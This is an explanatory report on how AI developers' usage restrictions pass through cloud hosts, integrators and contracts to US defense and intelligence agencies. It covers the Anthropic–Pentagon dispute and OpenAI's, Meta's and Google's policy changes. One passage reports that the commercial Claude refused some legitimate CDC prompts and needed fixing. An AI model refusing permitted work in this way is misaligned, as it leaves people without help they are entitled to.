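# Usage restrictions on frontier AI models in defense and intelligence clouds

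## How frontier models reach military and intelligence users

Usage restrictions on AI models are prohibitions that a developer places on its customers, in either a published policy or a negotiated contract. This report covers restrictions on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Most are large language models, which are trained on huge datasets and can answer questions, write code and, given software tools, carry out tasks with little supervision.

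US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely in government clouds, which are data centers that the government has approved to hold its sensitive or secret data. The developer usually cannot see what happens there. Anthropic's restrictions became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, after the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) told the company to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, the department began removing Claude from its systems, and the two went to court. How effective a restriction is in this setting depends a good deal on who runs the model, which is often not the developer.

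### From the developer to the agency

An intelligence analyst who wants a summary of two hundred field reports might open an application from an integrator, a contractor such as the data-analysis company Palantir. The application pulls the reports from the agency's databases and sends their text, with an instruction, to a copy of the model running in the data center of a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. The agency supplies the data, the users and the purpose. The developer trained the model and handed over the copy, but may have no further role in the exchange.

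Security duties are divided the same way. The Pentagon chief information officer's *Cloud Security Playbook Volume 1* (2025) makes the cloud host responsible for the physical security and cybersecurity of the infrastructure. The "mission owner", the agency or program using the cloud, is responsible for the software it puts there and for settings such as encryption and logging. The agency, not the developer, therefore has to turn on activity logging.

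The developer's role can be very small. In one of Anthropic's lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test each new version before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback and requests.

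One company can fill more than one of these roles. Google develops Gemini and runs a cloud. Palantir builds applications around other companies' models and operates its own accredited environment on top of AWS.

### Impact Levels, FedRAMP and the air gap

Before a cloud service may hold federal data, the government reviews its security, usually through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP grades services by the harm a breach would do, and its top grade is FedRAMP High. The Pentagon adds its own requirements. Its network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), assesses a service and can grant it a provisional authorization to host military work at a stated Impact Level (IL). The authorization belongs to a particular service, not to the company that sells it, according to slides on DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. Cyber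 Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025), a Pentagon list of authorized clouds, therefore has separate entries for AWS GovCloud at IL4, AWS GovCloud at IL5, and the AWS Secret Region at IL6.

The levels below come from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | Data it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information with no special controls | Public websites |
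| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but not for general release either | AWS GovCloud |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | AWS Secret Region; Palantir's environment on AWS |

DISA's impact level (IL) scale stops at Secret, and work above that level follows other policies. The Pentagon nonetheless uses the label "IL7" in announcements about classified networks, presumably for systems above Secret.

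The big step for a developer is from IL5 to IL6. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so data and software enter or leave only by deliberate transfer. According to Second Front, which sells software for defense clouds, DISA requires IL6 infrastructure to be physically separate from nonfederal and unclassified systems, to connect directly to SIPRNet (the Pentagon's network for Secret data), and to be staffed by US citizens with a Secret clearance.

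A developer's ordinary service cannot meet these conditions. A question from a member of the public to Claude or ChatGPT travels over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents. An analyst on a Secret network cannot reach those servers over the internet, and sending Secret text that way would be a security breach. Somebody must therefore install a copy of the model inside the accredited environment, where the data is.

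Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from a security consultancy, describes two ways for a provider to offer a service at IL6. It can use its own dedicated infrastructure, or it can deploy the service inside a cloud that already holds an IL6 authorization. AI developers therefore need other companies' infrastructure for practical rather than legal reasons. A developer could build and staff its own data center for classified data, but a young AI company has little reason to when AWS already has one. A security clearance does not remove this need. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects, but Claude still reached its classified users on infrastructure from AWS and Palantir.

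### Claude's route to classified networks

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defense agencies. Claude worked inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects models to an organization's data and routine tasks. Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running machine-learning models, handled the technical side. Both ran in Palantir's IL6 environment, which AWS supported. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage.

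The companies said the models could be used to review documents, find patterns in large datasets and help with urgent decisions, and that officials would keep their decision-making authority. They gave no results from government work, but Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions that Anthropic made for national-security customers, again through partners' platforms. Separate versions matter because the commercial one can hinder legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

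In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and for work at IL4 and IL5. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic to prototype AI tools for national security, including versions tuned on Pentagon data. The often-quoted $200 million was the agreement's ceiling, not a spending commitment. Google, OpenAI and xAI were part of the same effort (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In August an agreement between Anthropic and the GSA made Claude Gov available to all three branches of government.

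The best-known military system in which Claude worked is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and merging intelligence from many sources. Its place in the military has grown during 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered it converted into a program of record, meaning an established acquisition program. The language model is one component of Maven, so the Pentagon can keep Maven and change the model, as it has since done.

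### OpenAI's models on Azure, and GenAI.mil

OpenAI's models have been available through a shorter supply chain, because Microsoft both hosts and sells them as a service on Azure, its own cloud, which includes regions for government customers. An agency that buys this way contracts with Microsoft, and can build its own application on the service or hire an integrator to do it. OpenAI can place restrictions on the agency only through Microsoft's terms.

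GenAI.mil works differently again, because here the Pentagon runs the portal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced it in December 2025 with an email to the whole workforce. It began with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government, and Anthropic's Claude was on the list of models to follow until the dispute over usage restrictions ended that plan. On August 31, 2026 two more products arrived, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported: OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, and Grok for Government from Starshield AI. (Grok is xAI's model, and xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX.)

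All three hold IL5 accreditation, so personnel may use them with controlled unclassified information but not with classified information. The Department of War expects personnel to use ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI says it runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure, with safeguards in both the model and the platform. At launch, the portal's version of Gemini could check its answers against Google Search, which is impossible on an air-gapped network.

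The number of users has grown quickly, though the published figures do not all measure the same thing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, more than 1.7 million different people, out of a workforce of more than three million, had used the GenAI.mil portal since its launch, according to MeriTalk. In late September, Graham (2026) reported the newest figure, more than 2 million users in one week. If the last two figures are both right, roughly 300,000 or more people joined within a month of ChatGPT's and Grok's arrival. Michael's June remark that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" is harder to believe, because a running total of only 1.7 million at the end of August would mean that almost nobody had tried the portal and then stopped using it.

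The totals also don't show much about what people can do on GenAI.mil. In May the Pentagon counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) there. But in September an official told a reporter that they could not build agents on it or connect it to their inbox, and that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

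### Where a limit can sit

A developer can prohibit a use of its model by contract, train the model to refuse, or add software that scores, flags or blocks requests. A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, and it works only if they comply or someone discovers a violation. Trained behavior is part of the model and stays with every copy, even in an air-gapped data center. The added software, called a runtime safeguard, is separate from the model, and on a classified network someone other than the developer has to install and monitor it. The commercial Claude has all of these protections. The Northern District court found that Claude Gov has only some of them, and described its usage policy for Pentagon work as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

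### Who supplies classified networks in late 2026

For a time the Pentagon depended on a single model, Claude, for its classified work. Michael has called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any single developer can fall behind its rivals. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". The press release initially listed seven companies, and Oracle joined them later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The final list in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

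The companies on the list play different roles in supplying models. OpenAI and Reflection, a young company backed by NVIDIA, are developers. So in effect is SpaceX, which now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle are chiefly cloud hosts, and Google is both a developer and a host. Palantir is not on the list, though much of the classified use takes place in its Maven system. An agreement to deploy a model does not mean the model is already in use, and the Pentagon did not announce which models would run on which network, or when.

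Firmer evidence of actual use came in September, when Michael told reporters at a defense conference that about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he was a party to the dispute and gave no measurements.

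Anthropic may still be doing some national-security work. The court's August order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the company's Mythos model around April 2026, weeks after the order to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems.

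## Public usage policies and their exceptions for governments

A defense agency that wants to use Claude or ChatGPT starts with the same usage policy as the developer's other customers. The policy is a published list of what users may not do with the developer's models, and a contract makes it binding. For example, Anthropic's terms for federal buyers who go through the reseller Carahsoft require customers to follow the policy when they use the service and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance. A government exception lets selected agencies use the models in some ways that the policy prohibits for the public. The exception is normally a contract term too, and the developer does not have to publish it.

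A usage policy differs from both a law and a safety framework. It binds only customers, the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access, and the developer can rewrite it at any time. A law binds people whether or not they have signed anything, and courts enforce it. A usage policy can also ban things that are legal in many places, as OpenAI's does with real-money gambling. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what the developer itself commits to do before it releases a powerful model.

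A technical block stops a request without changing the customer's obligations. Under Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, a user who runs into a block has not necessarily violated the policy, and users doing legitimate security work can apply to have some blocks adjusted. In a statement that appears in an Amnesty International document, OpenAI (2026) similarly distinguished "policy-level restrictions" on customers from "model-level safeguards".

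Suppose a licensed arms manufacturer asks Claude to improve a torpedo's fuse. The manufacturer probably isn't breaking any law, but it is violating the usage policy's ban on weapons design. The request is unrelated to the safety framework, and the model may or may not refuse it.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. The version that replaced it omitted the words "military and warfare". It prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", and its examples were developing or using weapons, injuring others, destroying property, and unauthorized activities that violate the security of a service or system.

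The old wording banned military use as a whole. Read literally, it kept an army from using ChatGPT even to process purchase orders. The new wording banned harmful acts by anyone and allowed other military work. It was stricter in one respect, because the old examples had named only developing weapons and the new ones added using them.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Its changelog recorded only that the company had updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". Felix would not say whether the harm ban covered all military use, but said that the specific bans on weapons, injury,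 destruction of property and unauthorized security violations applied to the military as well.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, soon gave a second reason. She said in an interview at the World Economic Forum that the old text was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out uses the company approved of. CNBC's report of the interview, carried by NBC San Diego, also quoted a spokesperson saying that the policy still banned harming people, developing weapons, communications surveillance, and destroying property. OpenAI gave cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example of a use it welcomed, and told Engadget that this work was already under way (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*).

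Makanju's explanation is more convincing. The phrase "military and warfare" was clear, and the vaguer wording that replaced it made it harder to tell what a defense customer could do. The deletion makes much more sense as a decision to take some military work than as a clarification.

The critics The Intercept consulted thought OpenAI would go further than cyber defense. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in the narrow sense. She called it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no involvement with weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Her prediction has held up well, since by September 2026 ChatGPT was available in Maven, which is command-and-control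 software.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, argued that the new policy put legality and flexibility ahead of safety. Khlaaf pointed out that developing weapons and waging war are lawful to various extents, but that language models produce false and biased output, so using them in war could lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. The concern about reliability applied regardless of the policy's wording, but the criticism about legality was somewhat premature because the January 2024 text still banned weapons work even when it was lawful.

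Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the timing, given the reported use of AI targeting systems in Gaza, and said the vague language raised questions about enforcement. Enforcement of the old ban was also in question. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and a review of custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. The deletion may therefore have changed what OpenAI was willing to sell more than how military personnel used its products.

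### From a ban to an approval process

By October 2024, OpenAI had a procedure for deciding which military work to accept. OpenAI (2024) said its product policy and national security teams evaluated each proposed use against its policies and a list of values, including democratic values and accountability. It suggested scientific research, logistics, translation, summarization and the study of civilian harm as suitable work. The company kept its bans on harming people, destroying property and developing weapons.

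OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 29 of that year, made the approval process part of the public rules. Customers could not use its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In a way, this restored a ban on a whole field, but OpenAI could now lift it for any customer it chose. The same version prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, and automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

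That text did not settle whether approval could also lift the other bans, such as whether the weapons ban still applied to an air force that OpenAI had approved as a customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, answered the question. It keeps the weapons ban and extends the approval rule to law enforcement, but it allows the company to grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions for "otherwise prohibited uses" that the company considers beneficial and adequately safeguarded. Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms.

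OpenAI limits those exceptions through principles it published in July 2026. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. The principles do not otherwise categorically exclude intelligence operations or "offensive and defensive military operations". *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to OpenAI's existing work with the Pentagon and to future deals, and describes the restrictions in OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon agreement as consistent with them.

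OpenAI compares this system to common law, in which decisions on individual cases gradually clarify the rules. The comparison is a little generous, because courts generally publish their rulings, while OpenAI has promised to share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations. Outsiders can't tell from the November policy alone which bans apply to a given agency.

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

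Anthropic instead kept its general prohibitions and made exceptions to them by contract. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (September 2023) had no clause that let the company negotiate different restrictions with a government, but it did let US law enforcement organizations use Claude for back-office work and for analyzing data to locate missing persons. It banned everyone from designing or using weapons, gaining unauthorized access to computer systems, or tracking a person's communications without consent. Businesses also could not use Claude for "battlefield management applications", which the policy grouped with facial recognition and predictive policing as forms of covert tracking.

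Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, kept the bans on tracking and battlefield management and added a clause on governments. The clause allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and the safeguards adequate to mitigate the potential harms. It lists no permitted uses and could in principle cover many.

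Anthropic described its first exceptions that month, when it made two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available to US agencies through AWS. It said the exceptions were for "carefully selected government agencies" but did not name the agencies or explain how it selected them. The exceptions allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving advance warning of military activities.

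All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the level of Anthropic's models at the time under its safety framework. Since the permission was for foreign intelligence, it did not relax the ban on tracking people at home.

The 2023 policy had forbidden customers to "utilize" weapons, but the June 2024 list prohibited producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them. It omitted use, although according to the announcement a restriction on use remained. The omission was probably loose drafting, and other clauses against violence prohibited some of the same conduct, but a government lawyer looking for flexibility would have noticed it.

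Later versions of Anthropic's usage policy were much stricter. In 2025 Anthropic added a section on malicious computer and network activity, in response to AI agents' growing ability to carry out attacks. The current policy bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Its ban on tracking also covers the analysis of previously collected data. The clause on government contracts has not changed.

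Anthropic's public usage policy has become stricter, while its government contracts could still become more permissive. The policy now bans far more than mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, the uses at issue in the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

Critics reacted more strongly to the Palantir partnership of November 2024 than they had to the June exceptions. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, mocked the deal on X as a sign of how much Anthropic really cared about existential risks to humanity. Critics were partly objecting to Palantir itself, whose business with military, intelligence and immigration agencies had been controversial for years. Anthropic and Palantir had stressed in their announcement that officials would keep their decision-making authority. Anthropic had made its broader defense in its June statement, arguing that early warning of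 military activity could open "a window for diplomacy" to prevent or deter it. That argument is reasonable for intelligence analysis, but the same warning can also help an agency choose whom to strike, and Anthropic did not explain how it would tell these uses apart on a network it could not see into.

By 2025, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's usage policy and the Trump administration was angry about its limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which drew on reporting by Semafor.

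### Meta and Google

Meta's policy had been at least as restrictive on paper. Its Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, but their acceptable use policy banned uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors supporting them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta told reporters that it would make similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the ban remained for everyone else.

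Clegg argued that widely used American open models would strengthen US security and help the country compete economically with China. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an older version of Llama to build a military intelligence tool. Meta called that use unauthorized but could do little more, because a developer cannot cut off access to a model that someone has already downloaded. Meta's exception therefore mostly affected American contractors, who had a reason to obey the policy, rather than foreign militaries that were ignoring it.

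In February 2025, Google changed its AI Principles, a public pledge about what Google itself would design and deploy rather than a list of rules for customers. The company wrote them in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage with Google's AI. The 2018 version listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".

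On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead the global competition for AI leadership and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

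Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of many people at Google, and that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. The new principles do not require such work, but they no longer contain a specific promise that an employee could cite when objecting to a contract. By May 2026, Google had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

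### Three requests

The table compares how the public usage policies apply to three tasks that a US agency, acting lawfully, might give a model: summarizing intercepted foreign messages, planning an offensive cyber operation against a foreign network, and ranking possible strike targets for a human officer to approve. Some entries are a matter of interpretation.

| Policy | Summarize intercepts | Plan a cyberattack | Rank strike targets |
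|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before January 10, 2024 | Banned for the military; unclear for civilian agencies | Banned as warfare | Banned as warfare |
| OpenAI, from January 2024 | Unclear at first; possible after review by October 2024 | Banned | Probably banned |
| OpenAI, from October 2025 | Needs approval | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Needs approval | Possible by exception | Possible by exception, with heightened scrutiny |
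| Anthropic, September 2023 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Anthropic, since June 2024 | Allowed for selected agencies | Banned; no published exception | Banned; no published exception |
| Meta, before November 2024 | Banned as espionage | Banned as warfare | Banned as warfare |
| Meta, since November 2024 | Possible for US agencies | Possible for US agencies | Possible for US agencies |

The intercepted messages are the easiest case for Anthropic. An ordinary customer may not use Claude to monitor them, because the senders have not consented to anyone reading them. But the June 2024 exceptions were meant to let selected agencies do almost exactly this kind of work, such as producing a summary that reveals preparations for an invasion.

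OpenAI's position took longer to become clear. In January 2024, its spokesperson still listed communications surveillance as a forbidden use. It is debatable whether summarizing messages an agency has already collected counts as surveillance. By October, the company was naming translation and summarization as possible national security work, but it did not specify what kind of material.

A contract can rule out uses that a company's public policy would permit. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) records the Pentagon's assurance in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Under that agreement, the NSA could not use ChatGPT to summarize the foreign messages it intercepts, even though OpenAI's policy would have allowed the company to approve the task.

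Whether the 2024 rules banned the cyber operation depends largely on the word "unauthorized", which both companies used. A military hacker with a lawful order has authorization from the US government, but not from the owner of the foreign server. Anthropic's current policy resolves the ambiguity, because most of its hacking bans apply to anyone who lacks the authorization of "the system owner", which no target of an attack would give. OpenAI's 2025 text banned the "compromise, or breach of another's system", which also seems to cover a lawful attack. In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI rejected a categorical line between offense and defense, on the grounds that the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. The November policy added a way to grant the exception.

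Ranking targets is the hardest of these cases because a human makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, human review satisfied the rule on high-stakes decisions. The request still had to comply with the ban on using weapons, but one could argue that a ranked list is analysis and not the use of a weapon, which is the loophole Suchman had identified. Google's old pledge would probably have excluded a system built to rank targets, at least if it directly facilitated injury to people, but no specific provision in Google's principles has excluded one since February 2025.

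OpenAI now states that targeting is "not categorically disallowed", but that systems that automate substantial parts of it require closer review, including of whether people can effectively manage the system. Human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". An arrangement that gave an officer ten minutes to approve two hundred targets ought to fail this test. But OpenAI's principles do not require a human decision on every action, provided that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. They could therefore permit systems with considerably more autonomy than one that produces a ranked list of targets.

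Anthropic's public rule applies whether or not a human gives approval. The company has banned battlefield management uses since 2023, and it now bans targeting software too. Yet Claude was used in Maven for a long time. Either it was used only for the intelligence analysis that the published exceptions allowed, or the government's contracts contained wider exceptions than Anthropic had announced. The public policy doesn't show which is true, because the terms that bind an agency are in its contracts, which are often not directly with the developer.

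## How a restriction passes from the developer to the host, the integrator and the agency

When Palantir builds Claude into software for the Pentagon, a prohibition in Anthropic's contract with Palantir binds the Pentagon only if Palantir's contract with the Pentagon contains a matching one, because the Pentagon has made no promise to Anthropic. Contract lawyers call passing a term from one contract to the next "flow-down".

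Defense contractors are familiar with flow-down, but mostly of rules that start with the customer. The Pentagon writes a rule, for instance on cybersecurity, into its contract with a main contractor, which then has to impose the rule on its subcontractors. The rule usually reaches the subcontractors because the Pentagon is paying. A usage restriction starts with the developer, and the companies that have to pass it on to the agency might find the product easier to sell without it.

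### Who signs with whom

Claude's simplest route to an agency is through the reseller Carahsoft. The agency orders from Carahsoft, which pays Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for these federal buyers are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency, so the agency accepts the usage policy directly and Carahsoft doesn't have to pass it on.

Anthropic's standard terms let a customer use Claude to power products for its own customers, and require "Customer and its Users" to follow the usage policy. An integrator that signs such terms is the customer, and the agency's analysts are among its users. If an analyst breaks the policy, the integrator has breached its contract with Anthropic, even if nobody at the integrator knew. Whether the agency has also breached a contract depends on what it signed with the integrator.

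The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to a defense-specific version of Anthropic's usage policy for Claude. By January 2026, that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This made Anthropic's government exceptions wider than those it announced in June 2024, when it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations.

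The partners' agreement gave Anthropic their promise, which is weaker than one from the Pentagon. In a March 2026 memo, Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", which suggests that he also saw the restrictions as part of a contract between other parties. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, but the court connected the defense-specific policy to the partners in its account of the facts.

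Still, the Pentagon clearly thought the restrictions mattered. In the same memo, Michael complained about terms that would constrain the department more than the law does. In fall 2025 talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a new clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. It would have had little reason to mention contractors if it thought their agreements with Anthropic were harmless.

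Most plausibly, the Pentagon accepted the restrictions in practice by continuing to buy a product that came with them. If it had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the partner supplying it would have been in breach and might have lost the right to supply the model. But a partner's agreement with Anthropic could not oblige the Pentagon to report how it used Claude, to ask before an operation, or to accept the same terms next time. Anthropic does not dispute the last point. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit, it accepted that the department may choose its contractors, negotiate its terms, and manage contractors and subcontractors through ordinary procurement procedures.

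### What each party can do about a violation

Even an agency that accepts the usage policy directly gets more lenient terms than a business does. The table compares Anthropic's terms for federal buyers with its August 2025 terms for ordinary customers on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers.

| Situation | Business on Bedrock | Federal agency through Carahsoft |
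|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspects a violation | May suspend access on a reasonable belief | May suspend or terminate for a breach, as far as procurement law permits |
| The customer disputes it | 45 days of informal talks, then private arbitration | A claim under the Contract Disputes Act, while Anthropic keeps providing the service |
| Anthropic wants to end the contract without a breach | 30 days' notice | No general right to do so |
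| Anthropic changes its rules | New terms normally apply after 30 days | A new usage policy normally waits until the current order ends |
| A third party sues Anthropic over the customer's violation | The customer must defend Anthropic and cover the judgment | This duty does not apply to agencies under the federal law against unfunded spending |

The procedure for disputes probably matters most. Under the Contract Disputes Act, a company with a complaint against an agency must first take it to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, and can appeal afterwards. Anthropic's federal terms require it to comply with the officer's decision and keep performing until the dispute is finally resolved. If Anthropic accused an agency of using Claude for mass surveillance and the agency denied it, the government's contracting officer would rule first, and the agency could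 keep using Claude in the meantime. The terms also allow "immediate" termination for a breach, but only as the same law permits, so it is doubtful how far Anthropic could rely on that right once the agency contested the accusation.

Damages aren't much of a remedy either. The terms cap most damages at the fees Carahsoft paid Anthropic for the agency's use over the previous year, and exclude lost revenue and goodwill. Mass surveillance would mainly harm the people being watched, who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

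The delay in policy changes can also preserve old loopholes. The terms Carahsoft publishes come with the June 2024 usage policy, which has a gap on the use of weapons. An agency that ordered under that version could keep it until the order ended, even after Anthropic tightened the public policy, unless the agency bought more services or a change in the law forced an update.

Anthropic's position is even weaker when an integrator sits between it and the agency. A subcontractor has no contract with the government, so it generally cannot bring a contract claim against the government and has to persuade the main contractor to bring one for it. Anthropic would be asking Palantir to accuse one of its most important customers of breaking a rule that Palantir did not write. Anthropic could instead take action against Palantir, for example by refusing to supply new models, but that would also hurt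 every agency that had followed the rules.

### What the cloud hosts' terms require

AWS leaves the developer's rules in place. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on that service, and anyone who uses Claude agrees to Anthropic's license. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, but the buyer still has to accept a separate license for each model. Under an AWS clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, such models are "Third-Party Content" and using a model counts as accepting its terms. AWS also makes its customers responsible for obeying the license of any software they run.

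Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on AWS's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI to comply with the host's policies as well as Anthropic's. A Bedrock customer therefore may not do anything that either AWS or Anthropic prohibits.

The developer learns little about what customers do on these platforms. Another clause that ConductAtlas reproduces allows AWS to give a developer information about a customer's use of the developer's model, but not the customer's content. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Vertex AI similarly bound customers to its usage policy, and provided for Anthropic to receive usage data to monitor compliance. The terms gave the volume of a customer's use as an example of such data. Volume might show that an agency was using Claude heavily, but it could not show whether the agency was translating intercepted messages or ranking targets.

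When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, by contrast, its rules replace the developer's. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024). Those policies also seem to have been more open to military use. Microsoft has promoted its Azure OpenAI Service to defense and intelligence customers for tasks such as processing synthetic satellite imagery and building virtual training environments, with a general reminder to follow "responsible AI principles and policies".

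The developer's restrictions apply to the customer if the customer's contract includes the developer's policy, as on Bedrock. The host can then add restrictions but not remove any. If the host sells the model as its own service, under its own policy alone, the developer's published restrictions may not apply to the customer. The same model can therefore come with different rules depending on where an agency buys it.

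These are standard terms for commercial services, and a defense customer may negotiate different terms. Claude's first classified deployment ran on Amazon SageMaker inside Palantir's environment, not on Bedrock, and its contracts are not public.

### One clause, from Anthropic to an analyst

Suppose an agency has bought the location records of several million American phones. An analyst uses a Palantir application to ask Claude for a list of everyone who attended political protests in three cities. Almost anyone would call this mass surveillance of Americans, which the defense-specific policy prohibits. The prohibition has to pass through several steps before it can stop the analyst.

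1. Anthropic and Palantir agree on the ban. It can lose force here through vague wording, since "mass" could mean a thousand people or a million, or through an exception that they negotiate for a particular customer.

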